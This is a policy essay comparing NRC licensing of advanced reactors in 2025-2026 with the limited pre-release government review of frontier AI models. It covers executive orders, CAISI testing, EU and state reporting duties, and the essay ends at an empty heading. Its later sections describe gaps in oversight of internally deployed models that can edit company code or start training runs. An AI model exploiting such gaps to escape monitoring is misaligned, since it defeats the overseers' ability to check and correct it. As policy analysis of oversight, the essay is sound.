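Oklo restarted the process in September 2022 with a new plan for working with the NRC, according to Power Magazine's *Oklo Relaunches NRC Licensing Process for Nuclear Microreactor*. This time it raised the disputed subjects before applying. By 25 September 2025, the NRC's *Oklo Aurora Powerhouse* listed eight white papers that the staff had given feedback on, including one on the events that can start an accident and one on safety classification. In a readiness assessment, the staff had also commented on a draft of the first part of a new combined license application, and they were auditing material for the second part.

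The company had changed its tone as well. In 2020 its chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, talked about "challenging the current system", Power Magazine reported. In World Nuclear News' *Oklo Inc progressing towards licence application*, he said Oklo was trying to present its reactor the way the NRC was used to seeing light water reactors presented.

The new Aurora is a different reactor that uses liquid metal as coolant and produces up to 75 megawatts of electricity, 50 times as much as the first. Its core will contain far more radioactive material, so Oklo cannot simply repeat its argument that even an extreme release would do acceptably little harm.

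On 6 May 2026 Oklo (2026) announced that the NRC had approved its topical report on principal design criteria in less than half the usual time. Oklo can now cite these basic safety requirements in an application. It reached this point ten years after its talks with the NRC began, while Kairos took 19 months.

But Oklo has also found a way to build its first plant without waiting for the NRC, because the Department of Energy can authorize reactors under its Reactor Pilot Program. World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026) reported in June that the department had approved the preliminary safety analysis for the first Aurora in Idaho. In July the department cleared Oklo to load fuel and start up a separate reactor, the Groves Isotope Test Reactor in Texas, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026). Tomorrow's World Today's *Oklo's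 Advanced Nuclear Reactor "Aurora" Gets U.S. Design Approval* reported that Oklo was still seeking an NRC license for later commercial plants.

If the department completes its authorization, Oklo can run the first Aurora and then use the results in an NRC application, as the October 2026 rule on demonstration reactors allows. Those results could provide the kind of evidence that the staff lacked in 2020. But the first plant, which engineers know least about, will have started up with permission from the department that promotes nuclear power, and the NRC will have had no chance to refuse it.

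## The construction permits of 2026: early contact, deadlines and independence

While Oklo turned to the Department of Energy, three other developers obtained construction permits from the NRC for advanced reactors in 2026. Each had spent years talking to the agency's staff before applying, and the staff finished each safety review early. The NRC partly credits early contact. But President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to decide on new reactors within 18 months, so it is hard to tell whether the reviews finished early because the staff were well prepared or because they were rushing.

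### The three projects

TerraPower, which Bill Gates backs, plans to build Kemmerer Unit 1 near a retiring coal plant in Wyoming. Its Natrium reactor uses liquid sodium as coolant. The sodium heats molten salt, which the plant can store and use later to raise its output from 345 megawatts to 500. TVA's BWRX-300 at Clinch River received the next permit.

The last of the three permits went to the Long Mott Generating Station in Texas. The NRC (2026) announced it as the agency's first permit in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, and Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project* dates it to 9 November. X-energy designed the station's four helium-cooled reactors, which would supply steam and electricity to a Dow chemical complex.

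| | Kemmerer Unit 1 | Clinch River Unit 1 | Long Mott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 4 March 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Contact before filing | Several years, to March 2024 | February 2022 to April 2025 | 2018 to March 2025 |
| Topical reports | 13, all under review alongside the application | One from TVA and at least five from the reactor's vendor | No total available |
| Staff docketed the application | May 2024 | July 2025 | May 2025 |
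| Planned safety review | 27 months | 17 months | 18 months |
| Actual safety review | 18 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Docketing to permit | 21 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| Main work left for the operating license | Final design, sodium hazards, earthquake risk | Final design, cooling and stability tests, backup cooling | Final design and a new application |

The planned times come from schedules the staff set around the time of docketing. For Kemmerer, NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024) scheduled the final safety evaluation for August 2026, but the staff finished it in November 2025. World Nuclear News' *Clinch River application accepted for review* reported the 17-month plan for TVA. Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* reported that the staff finished a month early on Long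 Mott.

### What the permits leave open

A construction permit does not by itself approve a reactor's design. In approving Kemmerer, the commissioners noted that their "decision does not constitute approval of the design" (NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026)). Under Part 50, an applicant can ask the NRC to approve particular design features along with the permit. TerraPower did not ask, so the staff made no finding on the safety of any feature. The commissioners found that TerraPower had described its preliminary design well enough and had a reasonable plan for resolving the open questions by February 2031, when it expects to finish construction.

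One of the largest questions concerns the heat exchangers, where sodium heats the salt, because the two can react on contact. TerraPower intends to design heat exchangers that rule out a significant reaction, but it still has research to do. The permit requires TerraPower to report on that research every year, so that the staff can raise problems before the company applies to operate the plant. Unlike TerraPower's voluntary contact with the staff before it applied for the permit, these reports are mandatory.

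TerraPower's risk assessment is also unfinished. It does not yet cover earthquakes, internal fires, internal floods or high winds, according to *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (King, 2025), in which the NRC's senior staff official recommended the permit. The staff instead estimated what would happen if an earthquake caused several failures at once, and TerraPower then changed how it classifies and protects some equipment.

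Like Kairos, TerraPower relies on a series of barriers instead of a conventional containment building to hold in radioactive material. The staff accepted this for a preliminary design, and the advisory committee wants it to get special attention at the next stage. If the barriers then prove inadequate, TerraPower may have to alter a building it has already finished.

TVA is taking a similar risk at Clinch River. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that the containment and reactor building will use a type of steel and concrete construction that nobody has used before. It recommended further review when TVA applies for an operating license, by which time TVA may have built much of the structure. By contrast, the NRC settled the dispute over the AP1000's steel and concrete modules before it licensed Vogtle.

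At Long Mott, X-energy must finish the design and Dow must decide whether to build. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*.

These reviews therefore involved much less work than NuScale's certification, which required a complete design and took 41 months of technical review. Comparing 12 or 18 months with those 41 exaggerates how much faster the NRC has become.

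### Whether early contact saved time

When NRC staff finished a draft of the Kemmerer evaluation early, the agency pointed to extensive pre-application discussions and continuing technical exchanges with TerraPower as a reason, Power Magazine reported. TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, similarly described the 14,000-page application as "the culmination of years of pre-application engagement" in Power Magazine's *A Historic First*.

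The explanation makes sense. King wrote that TerraPower could find and resolve regulatory questions while still refining its design, and that the staff could learn about unfamiliar technology before they had to judge it. Early contact over Kairos's design criteria had worked the same way.

However, the early finishes are poor evidence for the value of early contact, because the staff had already allowed for it in their schedules. The 2024 letter to TerraPower lists pre-application talks and the readiness assessment among the factors considered in setting the 27-month schedule. NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2025) does the same for TVA. Early contact may be why the planned reviews were not longer, but it can explain the early finishes only if the staff had underestimated its value.

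The topical reports give mixed support for early contact. TerraPower submitted many of them early, but the staff were still reviewing 13 when they took up the application, and the 2024 letter lists those reports as work that competed with the application review. The staff approved each report with conditions, and later found that TerraPower had either met the conditions or could leave them until the operating license stage.

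Clinch River is a better example of early settlement. Before TVA applied, the NRC had approved at least three reports on reactor isolation, containment performance and control of the chain reaction from the reactor's vendor, GE Vernova Hitachi. The advisory committee had reviewed the first of them in October 2020, well before TVA's own talks began. In its letter on the permit, the committee credited early topical reports and the detail in TVA's application with making the review efficient. Even here, the staff did not approve the vendor's stability analysis until May 2026, a month before they completed their safety evaluation.

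Longer talks with the NRC did not go with quicker reviews in these cases. X-energy had been in contact with the NRC for about seven years when its partner Dow applied, compared with three for TVA, yet Dow's application took longer to review. NuScale's talks lasted even longer, and its review was the slowest of all. The designs and approvals differ too much for these cases to show that long talks are useless, but they show that years of meetings don't guarantee a quick review.

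The official review time also excludes work done before docketing. TVA received its permit 14 months after the staff docketed its application, but more than four and a half years after its pre-application work began. A developer that moves difficult questions into the early period makes the formal review look faster even if the total work stays the same. Doing so may still help the developer, which would have spent part of that time designing the reactor anyway.

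### Other reasons for the speed

King attributed the faster Kemmerer safety review to changes in how the staff worked. A small core team did much of the review, and the staff used audits heavily, wrote shorter explanations of their findings, and coordinated better with managers and the advisory committee.

The NRC staff also sent less of their work to the agency's lawyers. They asked for legal advice on the parts they thought posed the greatest risk, while other chapters got no legal review. King insisted that this saved time "without shortcutting any safety aspects". It probably did save time, but it also let the staff decide how much of their own work the lawyers would check.

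Some of the acceleration came before Trump's order. Nuclear News' *NRC gives TerraPower good news on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025) reported in February that the staff had moved their target for the final evaluation from August to June 2026. In July, six weeks after the order, the NRC (2025) moved it again, to the end of December 2025, and the staff finished a month before that. Seven of the nine months saved therefore came after the order.

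The agency has been inconsistent about how much the order mattered. In its July release it credited "frequent and productive engagements" with TerraPower and other efficiency gains. But Cowboy State Daily's *TerraPower's Kemmerer Nuclear Plant in Fast Lane With Accelerated Permit Review* (2025) quoted a statement that tied the new schedule to guidance from the ADVANCE Act and the recent executive orders. In December King wrote that the review was outside the scope of the order but still showed the NRC's "responsiveness to it". The simplest reading is that the 18-month limit did not formally apply to Kemmerer and the staff hurried anyway. They were already ahead of schedule before the order, and would probably have finished somewhat early without it.

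Kemmerer also got unusual priority, with staff continuing the evaluation when government funding lapsed from 1 October to 13 November 2025. Extra attention seems a weaker explanation for the shorter review at Clinch River, where the staff cut their estimate of the total work from 25,000 hours to 16,500, according to *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status* (Vivanco, 2026). The safety review shortened by nearly the same proportion, about a third, so the staff were not working many more hours each month. They did less work than first estimated, which could mean that they avoided wasted effort, looked less closely, or set the first estimate too high. Vivanco credited "review efficiencies" and good contact with TVA, and said that the staff had maintained quality.

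TVA also benefited from its 2019 early site permit, which had already dealt with site safety, environmental impact and emergency planning. The staff only had to supplement the earlier environmental study. The reactor was relatively familiar too. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) notes that the BWRX-300 draws on the design and licensing basis of a larger boiling water reactor, the ESBWR, and that the first one is already under construction in Canada. The staff knew all this in July 2025, which helps to explain why they planned a 17-month review for TVA and a 27-month one for TerraPower, but not why they finished TVA's review five months early.

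The site permit is itself a binding form of early review. If it saved TVA time, that is a stronger argument for early decisions on defined subjects than for early conversation.

The NRC shortened the environmental review for Long Mott. New nuclear plants have usually required a full environmental impact statement, which took three to six years in earlier commercial cases, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. The staff started with a shorter environmental assessment to determine whether the project would have significant effects. They concluded it would not, and finished in under a year.

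Repetition also speeds up reviews. In 2024, before the order, the staff completed the safety review of Kairos's Hermes 2 nearly four months ahead of schedule and with 60 percent fewer staff resources than for the first Hermes, Power Magazine reported. Kairos was using a similar reactor and many of the same approved documents, so this is the best evidence that staff can review a design much faster the second time.

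Finally, the applicants were unusually well funded. The Department of Energy offered TerraPower up to $2 billion in shared funding and supports Long Mott through the same program. It has given $400 million toward Clinch River, according to BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor*. Companies with this much support can pay for both years of talks and a complete application, so they might have had quicker reviews than a poorly funded startup even without the talks.

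Oklo's failed 2020 application is the obvious contrast to the 2026 permits, but it cannot show what early contact would have done for a well-prepared company. Oklo had talked to the NRC for four years and still applied with its main method unsettled, and its case is a single denial under earlier political conditions.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The best test of early approval would compare parts of the same application. Every chapter of TVA's application had the same deadline, staff and political climate. Some chapters relied on reports that the NRC had approved before TVA filed, while the stability analysis did not. If the staff spent fewer hours and asked fewer questions on the chapters with approved methods, early approval would explain the difference. The comparison would have to adjust for difficulty, because companies may settle their easiest subjects first. The NRC charges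 applicants by the hour, so it should already have much of the data.

Blue Energy's application for a BWRX-300 in Texas offers a way to measure the effect of TVA's site permit. The company submitted the first part in September 2026. If the safety review is quick but the site review is slow, the 2019 permit probably saved TVA a good deal of time. The comparison won't be perfect, because the NRC staff will have learned from the Clinch River review.

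Researchers could estimate the order's effect by comparing similar applications that the staff docketed before and after May 2025. Kemmerer's February 2025 schedule is useful because it predates the order, but it is only one case. Researchers would also need to separate the order's effect from that of the ADVANCE Act.

Comparing review times cannot show whether the staff became more efficient or less careful. To find out, the NRC could ask engineers who had no part in a review to repeat a sample of its chapters without a deadline. If they found the same problems, the fast review was good enough. The operating license reviews will also test this, but more slowly. If they reveal major unexpected problems in matters the staff could have examined in the preliminary design, that would suggest the staff moved too quickly.

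Self-selection will be the hardest explanation to rule out, since the NRC cannot randomly assign companies to early talks. The available evidence suggests that NRC staff review a reactor faster when they have already approved methods or a site for it. It gives much less support to the broader claim that early meetings caused the savings of 2025 and 2026.

### The order and the new rules

Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on license renewals within a year. The agency was to enforce these deadlines by limiting the hourly fees it could recover. The order also called for a reorganization of the NRC, a smaller role for its advisory committee, and a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance.

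The largest part of that revision is the rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, which covers much more than changes to certified designs. Several of its provisions would alter the balance between early review and later checks:

- A company could begin construction once the staff had docketed its application, subject to conditions on safety, security and environmental review.
- Plant owners could change some calculation methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable program for testing those methods.
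- The NRC could allow a reactor in a more densely populated area if a comparison of risks and benefits to society justified it.
- Some companies could use simpler quality assurance rules, and the NRC would stop overseeing certain suppliers.
- Early site permits would no longer expire.

The construction provision would make early contact more important. Work could start before the staff had reviewed the reactor's safety, when most of what they knew about it would come from pre-application talks. The NRC has already allowed some early work through exemptions. Its *Clinch River Nuclear Site Application* records that the agency let TVA excavate before receiving a permit, and on 7 May 2025, before the order, it granted TerraPower an exemption for the part of Kemmerer that generates electricity.

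The NRC estimates that the rule would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or $802 million if it discounts future savings at 7 percent a year. It acknowledges that some of the changes had not been priorities before the order.

By late November 2026 the NRC had finished only part of the rewrite. It had adopted the rule on data from demonstration reactors and the new tracks for contested hearings, which it had first proposed in March. Part 53 was also final, but Congress had required it long before the order. The largest rule, proposed in July, was not final, so the NRC missed the order's 23 November deadline for it, although it had beaten its deadlines on permits.

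None of the three permits needed the July proposal. The staff reviewed all of them under Part 50 and granted exemptions where those rules did not fit. Kemmerer needed four, including one that the staff granted without being asked. This weakens the claim that the regulations were the main obstacle to faster permits. They may still cause more trouble at the operating license stage, where the NRC must judge a finished design.

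### The case for moving faster

Supporters of the order argue that slow licensing keeps useful plants from being built. The order set a goal of increasing US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and criticized the NRC for guarding against remote risks without considering the downsides of excessive caution. Refusing or delaying a reactor does have consequences. In its environmental study for Kemmerer, the NRC found that if nobody built the plant, the effects of running existing power stations for longer or building others "could be substantial" and greater than those of the project.

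Review fees are a small part of the argument. At the NRC's full hourly rate for 2025, the 8,500 hours the staff cut from their Clinch River estimate would be worth about $2.7 million, while the project could cost billions. Time matters more because a developer has to pay its engineers and reserve places with suppliers while it waits. TerraPower raised more than $500 million in private capital in 2025, partly for these purposes. A predictable date may be as useful as an early one because a company can plan around it.

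Two of the three projects, though, still faced other obstacles to construction after the NRC issued their permits. When TVA received its permit, it had no date for starting construction and was still negotiating over who would share the costs. Dow has not committed to Long Mott. The months the NRC saved may not lead to electricity any sooner at either site.

### Independence and openness

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause, contrary to existing law and longstanding precedent on independent agencies. The law that created the NRC lets a president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House did not accuse Hanson of any of these. It argued that the president may remove people within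 the executive branch and that organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals.

Hanson's objection concerns the purpose of an independent regulator. Commissioners have to be able to refuse a particular reactor, even if a president is right that the country needs more of them. They are less likely to refuse one if they could lose their jobs for it. The staff may feel the pressure too, especially in early talks, where much of what they tell a developer is informal and the public sees only part of it.

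Since February 2025, another executive order has required independent agencies to send important regulations to the White House for review before publishing them. In the July proposal, the NRC says it considered the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security, as the ADVANCE Act and Trump's order both direct. Considering these benefits gives the NRC a formal reason it previously lacked to favor reactors, though it does not end the separation of regulation from promotion.

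The separation was incomplete at Kemmerer even before the order. Staff from the Department of Energy worked with NRC staff on the environmental study, so an agency that was helping to pay for the plant also helped to assess its effects. The arrangement avoided duplication, because the two agencies needed a single study to support both the permit and the funding.

Support for the Kemmerer permit appears to have extended beyond the president's allies. The commissioners approved it unanimously, and two of the five, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, were Biden appointees. The staff had pressed TerraPower on earthquakes, postponed one exemption it had requested, and listed what the company still had to prove. A critic could reply that every commissioner who voted knew what had happened to Hanson, but nothing in the record shows that any of them approved something they believed to be unsafe.

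There is stronger evidence that the process has become harder for outsiders to check. The public had 45 days to comment on the 553-page July proposal. At Clinch River, the advisory committee worked from an advance safety evaluation that its letter lists as nonpublic. In the Kemmerer case, the commissioners still carried out the mandatory review of their staff's work, but they have since given it up.

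That last review was limited, but the commissioners sent nine written questions to the staff and TerraPower, and the answers added useful information to the record. When asked how TerraPower would handle design changes during construction, the staff and the company agreed that they would consider a permit amendment if TerraPower significantly changed its basic safety requirements or lowered the safety classification of equipment. The staff also rechecked part of the environmental study in response to another question.

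Dropping this review did not obviously save time. The permit came about three months after the staff's final safety evaluation at Kemmerer, and also at Clinch River under the new procedure. Long Mott's took about one month, so later projects may benefit more, but on this evidence the NRC gave up a public check on its staff for an uncertain gain.

In the *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* announcement, Chairman Ho Nieh said, "Four months ahead of schedule is what the new NRC looks like", and called the agency's decisions rigorous and credible. Speed is easy to advertise here because the permits allow only construction. The harder decisions will come when these companies ask to load fuel. By then they will have spent billions of dollars, and the staff will have to judge the sodium systems, cooling tests and containment barriers that the permits left open.

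## What governments see of frontier AI models before release

TerraPower needed the NRC's permission to build its reactor and will need it again before loading fuel. A company that trains a frontier model in the United States needs no license at any stage, so federal officials see unreleased models mostly because developers choose to show them. The European Union and California require some reports, but governments still learn most of what they know about a model near the end of training or after it.

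### A repealed reporting rule and voluntary tests

The US government briefly required companies to give notice of training. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their plans for training very large models, how they protected those models from theft, and what their safety tests found. The order applied to training runs that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It worked like a compulsory regulatory engagement plan, since officials could learn what was coming but had no power to object. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 to collect the reports every quarter but never finished it. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

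The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, tests models that companies share voluntarily. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release". The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public reporting of the tests. This contact also begins late, because a major new model exists only once most of its training is over.

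In May 2026 NIST announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models for national security testing. By 2 June the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website, according to *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026).

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. NRC staff expected to spend 16,500 hours on TVA's construction permit, which would cost about $5 million, or half of CAISI's annual budget, at the NRC's full hourly rate for 2025. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and CAISI has had no permanent head since. By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing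 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in software. Anthropic first gave it to about 50 organizations so they could strengthen their defenses. On 2 June it said it would extend access to about 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

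Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

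The order also lets a developer ask whether a model still "under development" will be covered, so the two sides could talk earlier, during a training run. This is a little like sending the NRC a white paper, but the subject is much narrower. The NSA would say whether the model falls under the procedure, but the order does not provide for an early answer on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

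The whole procedure is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize a licensing or permitting requirement. An earlier draft set the review period at 90 days. Gold's industry sources said many companies wanted a shorter one because models were improving so quickly. The order is mainly about cyberattacks, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

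The agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. An official confirmed to CBS News that they finished the framework that month, but would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June, before the framework was in place, the government imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic responded by disabling two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Bloomberg journalists Eastland and Cook. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026).

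Export controls usually keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, but they can also cover access by foreigners inside it. Anthropic probably could not check every user's nationality quickly, which would explain why a restriction on foreigners also cut off Americans. Customers who had built the models into their own products lost access without warning, so the restriction was closer to shutting down a running reactor than to refusing a construction permit.

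The government intervened earlier in the model's life in OpenAI's case. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request, and for two weeks it limited access to selected organizations. De Mooy thinks the government had no legal basis for its informal reviews and relied on pressure, and that companies complied because resisting would have been worse for them. That description fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5, for which the government used an existing legal power.

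Both companies objected that the restrictions were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. Outsiders can't judge this because the government has not published its findings. Its basic reason is that a model that finds unknown software flaws helps attackers until someone fixes them, and a delay gives defenders time to fix them. This is a better argument for holding back GPT-5.6 than for withdrawing Fable 5, which attackers might already have used.

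The two cases also affect how voluntary the June order is. A developer can refuse to show the NSA its model, but developers now know that the government may use export controls against a model it dislikes. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how Anthropic's treatment will affect companies' willingness to comply.

### The complaint about hidden standards

Silicon Valley executives complained that the government was slowing releases in an ad hoc way. De Mooy, a policy consultant, considers it reasonable to review powerful models before release, but argues that developers need to know the rules and be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will face review. She also wants a maximum review period, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Under her proposal, a developer that disagreed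 with a decision would get written reasons and a way to appeal.

De Mooy points out that in the GPT-5.6 case, nobody had defined when the 30 days would start, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when time ran out. By August, about 100 organizations had early access to restricted models, and the government had not published how it chose them. By contrast, Oklo had the NRC's objections in writing and a right to a hearing.

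There are good reasons to keep some of the standard secret. Attackers could learn from a public benchmark which techniques worry the NSA, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. De Mooy agrees that some technical details should stay classified. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still be open about deadlines and appeals. Export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

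The obvious public threshold for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, and a small amount of later training can change what a model can do. De Mooy would therefore use computation to decide which models to examine, and then test what those models can do.

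The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. Combining the two roles is not unusual, since the NRC also writes rules and applies them, but the NRC's rules are public and its independent advisory committee gives a second opinion.

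The public now gets less information from CAISI, too. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. In August members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped. By 3 September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked CAISI to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings, though others think being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money.

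Before the June order, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over the limits the company placed on its models in classified systems. There is no public evidence that this dispute influenced the decision on Fable 5, but political motives would be easier to rule out if there were public criteria for such decisions.

### The proposed watchdog

Developers wanted a more predictable reviewer, and in July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed creating one. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organization that oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would sit on its board. The most advanced developers would have to submit new models for review before selling them.

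Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the administration for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials briefed Trump on the idea in mid-August. He then called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who opposed it, according to a Politico story reported in The Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China.

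OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of the month, the planned body was reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

The companies would still need help from Congress. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026) explains that rivals could be accused of running a cartel if they agreed among themselves on limits for new products. FINRA has a basis in federal law, and the SEC must approve its rules. FINRA is also an imperfect comparison because it does little to vet individual financial products before they go on sale, while the AI body's main job would be to review individual products.

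Others worried about who would control it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone. In September Bessent himself warned a House committee against letting the large labs capture regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed a much weaker document, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, check those controls internally, hire an outside auditor, and send the findings to a committee of its own board for oversight. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and puts no federal agency in charge of supervising it.

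On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies advise companies to carry out a structured risk assessment before each training run and then have their own leaders decide whether to begin, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Congress had not created the watchdog by early December. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which proposed a government review instead. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release or after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day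 extension, and a company would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model.

If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. A reactor developer gets no such permission if the NRC misses its 18-month limit. This rule would protect AI developers from indefinite delay, but it would also let a model through if the NSA had too few people to finish testing it.

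The bill was still in committee in November. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for binding rules, including a possible power to block training. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that large companies could afford such rules and small ones could not. Two days later *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article carried by Ya Libnan, described the weeks since Amodei's first appeal in September as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

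### Duties in Europe and the states

European law gives officials earlier notice. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning its failures could harm people on a large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because companies reserve computing hardware in advance, this duty can arise before training begins. Officials learn from the notice that a large model is coming, but the notice does not give them access to the model or make training depend on their approval.

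The EU's code of practice sets out one voluntary way to meet the Act's other duties. A company that signs must write a general safety and security framework, then give the Commission a detailed report on each such model when it puts the model on the market. The code also calls for lighter tests during development, at points the company chooses in advance. The company must reassess the risks when a model changes materially, but Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the company itself decides which changes are material.

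California's law on frontier models, SB 53, explicitly covers a company's internal use of its own models. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from that use, normally every quarter, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar provisions but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and also requires developers to register with the state. Neither law gives officials the model or the test data behind a summary, or provides for independent checks.

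| Arrangement | Is it binding? | When contact begins | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | It was, until its repeal in January 2025 | Before training | Training plans, security measures and test results |
| CAISI testing agreements | No | Shortly before release or after it | Access to major new models |
| June 2026 order: asking whether a model is covered | No | During training, if the developer asks | Enough information for the NSA to decide |
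| June 2026 order: access to the model | No | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | The model, for testing |
| EU notice | Yes | Before or during training | Notice that a model reaches the threshold |
| EU code of practice: model report | For companies that sign | At release | A detailed account of the model's risks |
| California and New York laws | Yes, in New York from January 2027 | Once the company uses a model internally, which may be before release | Risk summaries and incident reports |
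| White House Accord | No | During training | Nothing, since the reports go to the company's board |

### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these arrangements depend on a model being released. Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules that were in force or proposed at the start of 2026, and found that under them officials would see little of the models that companies use only internally.

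AI company employees often use versions of models with fewer restrictions than the public gets. Some of these versions will comply with any request, and a company may let them edit its code or start new training runs. The company can also keep changing them without ever finishing a version that would prompt a new assessment. Once a model is public, officials can learn about its faults from the customers and researchers who find them and the journalists who write about them, but they have no such help with a model that stays inside the company.

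The legal gaps differ by jurisdiction. In Europe, internal use can count as putting a system into service, but the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. Until then, officials mainly have the company's general safety framework. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both rely partly on the word "extensively" to determine when internal use counts, but neither defines it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let officials demand code, data and the model itself if they knew which company to ask, but they could act against a company only if it released the model.

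Kwon and Casper contrast this with the NRC's inspectors, who work at nuclear plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in. The NRC has that access because it licenses the plants, but an AI developer can use a new model internally without anyone's permission.

Kwon and Casper studied the wording of the rules, so their findings do not show how much companies have disclosed. California's summaries are confidential and may give the state more information than outsiders realize, but the state would still rely on the company's account.

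The gap matters more if companies keep their most capable models to themselves. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. If a company holds a model back for that reason, the 30-day review under the June order may never start and the European model report may never fall due, even though the company's engineers could still use the model to build the next one.

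## Proposals for regulator contact during AI training

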